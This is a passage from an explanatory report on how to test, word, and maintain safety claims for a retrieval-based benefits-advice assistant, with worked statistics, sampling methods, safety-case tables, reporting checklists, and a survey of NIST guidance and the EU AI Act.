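Usually the public knows neither N nor d. Vals AI cites more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which practitioners used AI to prepare court submissions with invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Nobody has a matching count of all submissions prepared with AI, and the total doesn't separate legal research tools from general chatbots. Courts are unusually likely to catch these errors because judges and opposing lawyers look up citations. The widow has no opponent checking her answer, so she may assume that she misread the deadline, or may never learn that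 she had a right to appeal.

Detection can depend on luck, even in court. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with briefs that a lawyer had drafted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. He accepted that they contained inaccurate quotations generated by AI. According to the opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges' first clue was a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The case shows that false quotations could still reach a court through a current legal product, but it doesn't show whether they are rarer than in 2024.

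Public reports also arrive months late. The AI Incident Database's *Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris* dates the incident to October 2025, when the lawyer filed the main brief, more than five months before the decision. EchoLeak became public about five months after Aim Labs reported it, and GeminiJack about six months after Noma reported it. A lack of reported incidents in the first few months after a product's release is therefore very weak evidence that the product is safe.

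Incident counts are also a poor way to compare products, because they depend on how much each product is used. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* reports that OpenEvidence, a medical assistant, handles over one million queries a day. If it failed once in 100,000 queries, it would produce about 3,650 failures a year. The benefits assistant, with a million queries a year and a failure rate of 0.1%, would produce 1,000. OpenEvidence would have more than three times as many failures even though its failure rate was 100 times lower.

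### Logs, sampled review and user reports

Unlike outsiders, the benefits office knows N and can estimate p directly by having advisers review a random sample of real answers. Unlike the original 300 questions, this sample automatically reflects what claimants ask and how they word it.

If advisers reviewed 50 random answers a week for a year and found none unsafe among the 2,600, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate would be about 0.12%. That figure describes the current assistant only if nothing important has changed. If the provider replaced the model halfway through the year, only the later 1,300 answers would be evidence about the new model, and the bound would be 0.23%.

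Reviewing a sample of answers is a slow way to find rare failures. The table assumes a million queries a year, 50 reviewed answers a week and advisers who recognise every unsafe answer they see.

| True failure rate | Unsafe answers per week | Time for a 95% chance of reviewing at least one | Unsafe answers given by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 192 | 6 weeks | about 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 60 weeks | about 1,150 |
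| 0.01% | 2 | 11.5 years | about 1,150 |

The last column is the same in every row because a rarer failure takes longer to find but harms fewer people each week, and the two effects cancel out. If advisers review a fraction f of all answers at random, about 3/f unsafe answers will occur before they have a 95% chance of having seen one. Here f is about 0.26%, which gives about 1,150 unsafe answers. To reduce that to 30, they would have to review 10% of all answers, or nearly 2,000 a week.

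A simple random sample also includes few answers from small sources. If the letter archive supplies 2% of answers, advisers will review about one answer a week that uses it. They could review more answers that use letters or mention deadlines, as long as they record how they chose the answers. If they review half the deadline answers and 1% of the rest, each reviewed deadline answer should count twice and each of the others 100 times in the overall rate.

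User reports can reveal failures that a small sample misses, but they favour faults that users can see. A claimant notices a broken link at once but may not discover that a deadline was wrong until the office rejects her appeal. Reviewing a random sample of answers helps estimate how many faults go unreported. If advisers found 20 unsafe answers in the sample and only one of the affected claimants had complained, the estimated reporting rate would be 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

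Companies may already have large collections of reviewed answers. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its experts had rated hundreds of thousands of answers, which it used to tune its model. Like test questions used to improve a prompt, those answers can't show how often the tuned version fails, so the benefits office would need to review a fresh sample of answers after each change.

For every answer, the office could log the query, the retrieved chunks and their dates, the prompt, the provider, the model version and the recipient. If a claimant reported a wrong deadline, staff could then trace it to the outdated page, find all other answers that used that page and contact the claimants who received them while they still have time to appeal. The logs would also contain details of people's illnesses and debts, so the office would have to restrict access and delete the logs when it no longer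 needs them.

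## How to write a safety claim and state what remains uncertain

A clean test of the benefits assistant is good evidence for a narrow safety claim but very weak evidence for a broad one. The table lists five claims and the minimum evidence each needs, assuming the labels are correct.

| The assistant rarely gives unsafe answers... | Least evidence | Assumption that carries the step | What would refute the claim |
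|---|---|---|---|
| to these 300 questions | One clean run | The system in use is the one tested | Several unsafe answers when someone repeats the run |
| to new questions about the same ten sources | A random sample of real questions (300 clean answers for a 1% limit) | Future questions resemble the sample | A clearly higher rate in a random review of live answers |
| with new sources of the same kind | A random draw of sources (59 without a failure, to show that fewer than one in twenty are bad) | The next source comes from the list used for the draw | Too many bad sources among those the office connects |
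| with other prompts, settings or providers | A test of every combination the office will use, or a random draw from a list of them | Nothing outside the list changes, such as the provider's software | A rate above the limit in a combination on the list |
| under attack | Tests by attackers who adapt, with stated access and number of tries | Real attackers have no more skill, access or tries than the testers | An attack that succeeds more often than claimed, within the stated limits |

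One clean run also puts an upper limit of about 1% on the average failure rate for the same 300 questions. Ten clean answers to each question would lower that limit to 0.1%, because the model randomly samples a new answer each time. The limit for new questions would stay at 1%, because the test would still contain only 300 questions.

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to another. Testing 59 sources with one provider gives a developer no evidence about a second provider.

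Testing on randomly drawn questions or sources gives the developer a reason to expect that future ones will resemble those tested. This reasoning doesn't extend to future attacks, because nobody can draw a random sample from attacks that haven't been invented yet.

### Joining claim, argument and evidence

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power make claims like these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites a definition from these industries that requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the benefits assistant would therefore not cover the same software in a hospital.

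*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Developers in sectors such as energy and transport had mainly shown that they followed design rules, and critics objected that these rules didn't make them assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case has to show an outcome instead. "We used the best available tests" describes a process, and a system can still be dangerous after those tests.

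Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. A simple safety case for the benefits assistant might look like this.

| Objective | Argument | Evidence | Where it could fail |
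|---|---|---|---|
| Few false statements | Random questions from claimants drew no unsafe answers | 300 labelled answers | Claimants start asking about something new |
| No private letters shown to others | Software passes the model only the claimant's own letters | Code review and tests with several accounts | A clerk misfiles a letter |
| Little help with harmful requests | The model refuses even when a document contains the answer | Harmful requests with such documents in the prompt | A new source covers a subject nobody tested |
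| Few successful hidden instructions | Adaptive attackers rarely succeeded, and software removes unapproved links | Attack tests on the whole system | Someone finds a new technique |

In the argument, the developer explains why the evidence is relevant to the objective. The 300 labelled answers are evidence only about past answers unless the developer gives a reason to think that next month's questions will be similar.

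If the case depends on four statistical limits, the developer has to divide the permitted error among them, as with limits for several configurations. For 95% confidence in all four together, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each, which raises the limit after 300 clean answers from 1.0% to 1.45%.

The office should also set the objective's maximum acceptable rate of unsafe answers before the test. If it can accept one unsafe answer in a thousand (0.1%), an upper limit of 1% from the test doesn't meet the objective, even though the result is correct.

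### Wider sampling and arguments from design

The developer can support a claim wider than the original tests by sampling from the wider population. The office could choose prompts and providers at random, as well as document collections. This works for any kind of failure that labellers can recognise, but it takes a lot of labelling and covers only what is on the list being sampled.

The alternative is an argument from design, which shows that a failure can't happen, whatever the documents contain. For example, the access check uses software to search only the claimant's own letters, so other people's letters never reach the model and it can't repeat them. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the text of the letters, so it also holds for a new provider and for a letter with hidden instructions.

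The way to test such an argument is to ask which failures it leaves.

| Possible failure | Does the access check prevent it? | What else the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats another claimant's letter from the archive | Yes, if the check works | Tests for every type of user |
| A clerk files a letter under the wrong claimant | No | An audit of randomly chosen files |
| A claimant's own letter contains a neighbour's details | No | A rule on what to remove before indexing |
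| The provider's cache returns an answer written for someone else | No | A contract that rules out shared caches, and tests with several accounts at once |
| Someone signs in with a stolen password | No | Stronger identity checks |
| The assistant gives a false deadline | No | The test with claimants' questions |

The access check therefore supports the claim that the model never receives one claimant's filed letters when another claimant asks a question, but not the broader claim that the assistant protects privacy.

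A similar design could reduce false deadlines. The model would identify the type of decision, and software would insert the deadline from a table kept by the office's editors. If the software also blocked any other deadline, the model could no longer give a one-month deadline as two months. But the model could still choose the wrong type of decision, and the table could be out of date. The system would have fewer ways to fail, but the developer would still need to test it on real questions.

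Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend protecting the whole system through measures such as curating the documents, filtering inputs and outputs, and adding safety instructions to the prompt. These can all help, but most of them don't support an argument from design. If a filter relies on a model to recognise harmful text, the argument depends on how often that model is right, which the developer has to measure.

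### What a test report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report whether the result applies to the system in front of them. For a RAG system, the report needs at least:

- the system's version, the exact model version and the provider;
- the full prompt, including any instructions the provider is known to add;
- the retriever, embedding model, chunk size, number of chunks and filters;
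- each source, with the date of the saved copy;
- how the developer chose the questions and sources, and whether anyone had used them to improve the system;
- the definition of an unsafe answer, and who applied it;
- the number of questions, answers per question and unsafe answers, for each source as well as in total;
- the upper bound, its confidence level, and any assumed correlation between questions;
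- the error rates of the judge or labellers, and how the developer measured them;
- the attacks tried, the attacker's access, the number of tries and the number of distinct techniques;
- failed requests and empty responses, and whether the developer counted them;
- what the test left out;
- the changes that would make the result out of date.

Documentation for the model alone would leave out most of this. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) offer draft NIST templates for datasets and models. They define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the prompt, the retriever and any filters. They leave whole systems to later work because documentation practices at that level are less mature. The benefits developer can ask the provider for a completed model template, but will have to document the rest of the system without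 a template.

Amironesei and Dunietz also point out that evaluation results can help attackers as well as customers. The office could publish the number and types of attacks, and share the text of successful attacks only with reviewers.

Developers differ in how precisely they state the limits of their results. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 omits the count readers need to calculate a rate per response. The technical report on the Beam model does better because its warning about the automated attacker states which comparison to avoid and why.

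Indira Saravanan and Fraser list the limits of RAG-Safety-Bench, including its single document source and small models, but omit these limits when they conclude that safety tests without retrieval do not transfer to RAG systems. Their results better support the narrower claim that, in five open models, safe behaviour without documents did not guarantee safe behaviour when the prompt included an article containing the harmful answer.

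### Uncertainty with and without a number

The developer can put a number on uncertainty that comes from a known process, such as drawing 300 questions at random or testing the advisers on answers with known errors. The developer can also measure the variation from the model's random choice of words by asking the same question several times.

Some uncertainty hasn't been measured only because nobody has run the test. For example, the developer doesn't know how much the second provider's answers differ, but could find out. A report should describe this difference as untested and, if possible, state how large a test would be needed to measure it.

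The developer cannot reliably measure some other uncertainties with any test available today. Next year's benefit reforms may lead claimants to ask new questions. An attacker may invent a new technique, or the assistant may cause a harm that the definition of "unsafe" left out. The report should describe these uncertainties in words and list what the office will watch for.

Conditional figures fall in between, such as the 6.6% limit that follows from an assumed correlation of 0.2. The report should always state the condition alongside the figure. NIST similarly recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

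The interval around a score does not include uncertainty about whether the score measures the right thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards qualities that are easy for a machine to score. If the developer of a benefits system reported faithfulness as safety because faithfulness is easy to score automatically, testing more questions would narrow the interval, but the score would still not measure safety.

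### Three ways to word the result

Suppose the developer drew the 300 questions at random from a year of claimants' letters, 30 for each source, and two advisers checked the answers. To test the advisers, a colleague mixed in 40 answers with realistic errors, and they caught 38. The office could describe the result in three ways.

This version overclaims:

> Our assistant is safe. It gave no harmful answers to 300 questions, so you can rely on it for any question about benefits.

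The count is accurate, but it doesn't justify either conclusion. A system that fails once in 200 answers has about a 22% chance of passing this test. "Whatever you need to know" also extends the result to subjects outside the ten sources, and leaves a claimant who trusts it with no reason to check a deadline.

This version is so hedged that it says nothing about the assistant:

> No AI system is perfect. The assistant may sometimes make mistakes, and results may vary. Please check important information.

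This statement would be equally true of an assistant that was wrong half the time. No test result could refute it, so it can't help the office decide whether to release the assistant. A warning to check deadlines is advice rather than a safety claim, though it is still useful to claimants, especially if it includes where to look.

The evidence supports this version:

> We tested version 3.2 of the assistant in September 2026, with the model, provider, prompt and search settings in the attached record and the documents as they stood on 1 September. We drew 300 questions at random from letters that claimants sent us between September 2025 and August 2026, 30 for each of the ten sources. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained a false or unsupported statement that could cost a claimant money or a right. Two benefits advisers checked one answer to each question and found none unsafe. Allowing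 for errors they may have missed, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of answers to such questions are unsafe, if each source gets the same number of questions. For any one source, the limit is 14%. We have not tested attacks or other sources, prompts or providers. This statement lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if anything in the record changes.

The version number, record and document date identify the tested configuration. Without them, an office that changed provider could go on quoting the result.

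The developer can calculate a limit only because it "drew at random" from the letters. Taking letters from a whole year matters because claimants may ask different questions when benefit rates change. "Such questions" covers only questions that people put in letters. Someone typing on a phone may write less and leave out facts that affect the answer, and the test can't show how often that would matter.

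Readers can tell from the definition of "unsafe" which failures the advisers looked for. The advisers did not look for private details, so the statement doesn't cover disclosure of them. Readers can also tell from "one answer to each question" that the test didn't check whether a second answer would have been the same.

The 1.5% figure adjusts the test result for errors the advisers may have missed. They caught 38 of 40 planted errors, so their true detection rate could be as low as 83%. With the permitted 5% error split between the two estimates, the result is 1.22% / 0.83, or about 1.5%. The calculation assumes that real errors are about as easy to notice as the planted ones.

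"95% confidence" describes the method. If many developers used the method on random samples, at most about 5% of them would get an upper limit below their system's true failure rate. The phrase doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's failure rate is below 1.5%, since that chance would also depend on what the developer believed before the test.

The condition "if each source gets the same number of questions" matters because the overall limit would be about 7% if half of all real queries concerned housing benefit. Stating the 14% limit separately keeps readers from applying the overall figure to the one manual they care about.

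The untested conditions listed are the changes the office is most likely to make, so a manager can see that switching to a cheaper provider would require a new test. The claim also has an expiry date because some changes may go unnoticed.

With a million queries a year, 1.5% is 15,000 unsafe answers. The office still has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough, preferably after measuring how often its human advisers make the same kinds of mistake.

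### When to test again

A safety claim must be maintained for as long as the system is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists this "through-life process" among the usual features of a safety case. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected improvements in how people use a model, and prepares a new safety case once that allowance runs out. The benefits office could agree on similar triggers for a new safety case before release.

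| Change or event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new source | Label at least 59 random questions about it for a 5% limit, and rerun the old questions |
| A revised page in an old source | Write new questions about the page, and recheck old ones that now retrieve different chunks |
| A new prompt, model version, provider, chunk size or number of chunks | Repeat the whole test, including the attacks |
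| A sign that the provider's answers have changed | Label a sample at once, and repeat the whole test if the change is confirmed |
| New users, such as the office's own advisers | Test a random sample of their questions |
| A new power, such as sending emails | Revise the threat model and test attacks before release |
| One letter shown to the wrong claimant | Switch off access to the archive and find the cause |

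Some of these tests take less work than they seem to. If only the documents change, the developer can run the retriever on all 300 old questions and compare the chunks. When a question retrieves the same chunks in the same order, and nothing else has changed, the old answer is still valid evidence. The advisers need to label new answers only for the remaining questions.

A single unsafe answer doesn't refute a claim that fewer than 1.5% are unsafe. If advisers review 50 random answers a week, they will check 200 in four weeks. At a true rate of 1.5%, they would expect to find three unsafe answers and would find seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven would be a good trigger for withdrawing the claim and investigating. The live sample reflects how often claimants use each source, so a high rate could also mean that claimants often use a weak source, but the office would need to act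 in either case.

A claim that rests on the access check has no permitted failure rate. Showing even one letter from the archive to the wrong person refutes it, and the office should then suspend that feature without waiting for more failures.

Someone has to be responsible for each of these duties. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop whose participants saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The workshop report also stresses detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside suppliers. The benefits office could require its provider to notify it of changes to the model, filters or caching, and of any incident that affects claimants. The office should keep checking the answers itself, because a provider may not realise that a change matters.

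Official guidance on monitoring is still limited. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### The dispute over numbers

Some risk assessors want every safety claim to include a failure limit and a confidence level. Others think such figures look more precise than they are, because they leave out uncertainty about the assumptions behind the calculation.

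The best argument for stating risk in numbers is that other people can check and act on them. "The risk is low" could mean one unsafe answer in a hundred or one in a million, and the developer and the office may each assume a different figure. People can show that a numerical limit is wrong, and the office can compare it with the error rate of human advisers. Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical objective for a much graver harm, in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or higher.

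The best argument against numbers is that the calculation may be sound while the picture of the world behind it is wrong. The total risk has two parts:

risk = Pr[assumptions hold] × risk if they hold + Pr[assumptions fail] × risk if they fail

Suppose the benefits assistant fails on 1% of questions under the tested conditions, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the provider has since changed the model in a way that raises the rate to 20%. The expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. More than two thirds of that comes from the possible model change, which the test did not cover. Testing more questions under the old conditions would not reduce that part.

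The problem is far greater for very small risks. If the argument behind a figure of one in ten million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, the risk given that flaw must be below one in ten thousand for the total risk to stay within one in ten million. No one could establish that by testing. Even without such a flaw, supporting the figure directly would take about 30 million years of operation without an event.

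Supporters of numerical claims can reply that the same doubts apply to verbal claims, where they are harder to find. Stating a correlation of 0.2 gives critics a specific assumption to challenge, which "reasonable confidence" does not. Developers can also show how the result depends on an assumption, for example by reporting both the 1.0% limit for a correlation of 0 and the 6.6% limit for 0.2.

Sceptics can answer that developers can vary only the assumptions they have thought of. A range from 1.0% to 6.6% doesn't allow for a folder of superseded guidance that someone connects next month, even though the range looks complete. Readers also tend to remember the smallest number. Buhl and colleagues report a related complaint from some critics, who see safety cases as a source of false assurance because a sound case is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is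 little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Numbers are well justified for the part of a claim that rests on a random sample, and leaving out the 1.5% limit would deprive the benefits office of the best information it has. The sceptics have the stronger case about extending the claim from tested to untested conditions, because any probability the developer assigned to "the provider hasn't changed anything important" would be a guess. Multiplying the limit by that guess would make the result look more certain than it is. The developer should give the limit, list the assumptions beside it, and say what would show that each one is false.

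### Official requirements

NIST published several relevant documents in 2026, all voluntary and most of them drafts. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March on a draft guide to defining, running and reporting automated tests, and acknowledged that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's advice that evaluators should qualify their claims and recognise that the prompt format or test environment may shift the results in ways the statistical analysis leaves out. This advice applies to the benefits developer, whose limit of 1.5% includes no allowance for a different prompt.

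The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further. They had tested 14 advanced models as agents, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want evaluators not to present one run as proof of reliable performance, to report how severe failures are as well as how common, and to state whether a person will check the output. A limit of 1.5% might be acceptable if trained advisers read every draft, but not if claimants act on the answers alone.

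NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, starting from their objectives. It suits a whole RAG system better than a template for models does. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. A newer draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure the help that AI gives people, not how often an assistant's answers cause harm.

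The International Network's guide advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they begin, because the definition limits the claims they can make. It also recommends testing under conditions close to actual use and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it leaves out attack tests and the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with wording a safety claim.

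The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the system was tested for and that users can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Under Article 15, the instructions must declare the accuracy level and the measure used, and the system must be resilient to errors and attacks such as planted data. Neither article prescribes a confidence level, so a provider could satisfy the wording by reporting an accuracy percentage without the size of the test.

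These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The listed uses include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. That probably excludes an assistant that only explains the rules but includes one that also judges a claimant's eligibility. The office's statement already gives an accuracy measure, the level of accuracy and several circumstances that would affect it. To meet Articles 13 and 15, the office would also have to test and describe the assistant's resistance to attack.
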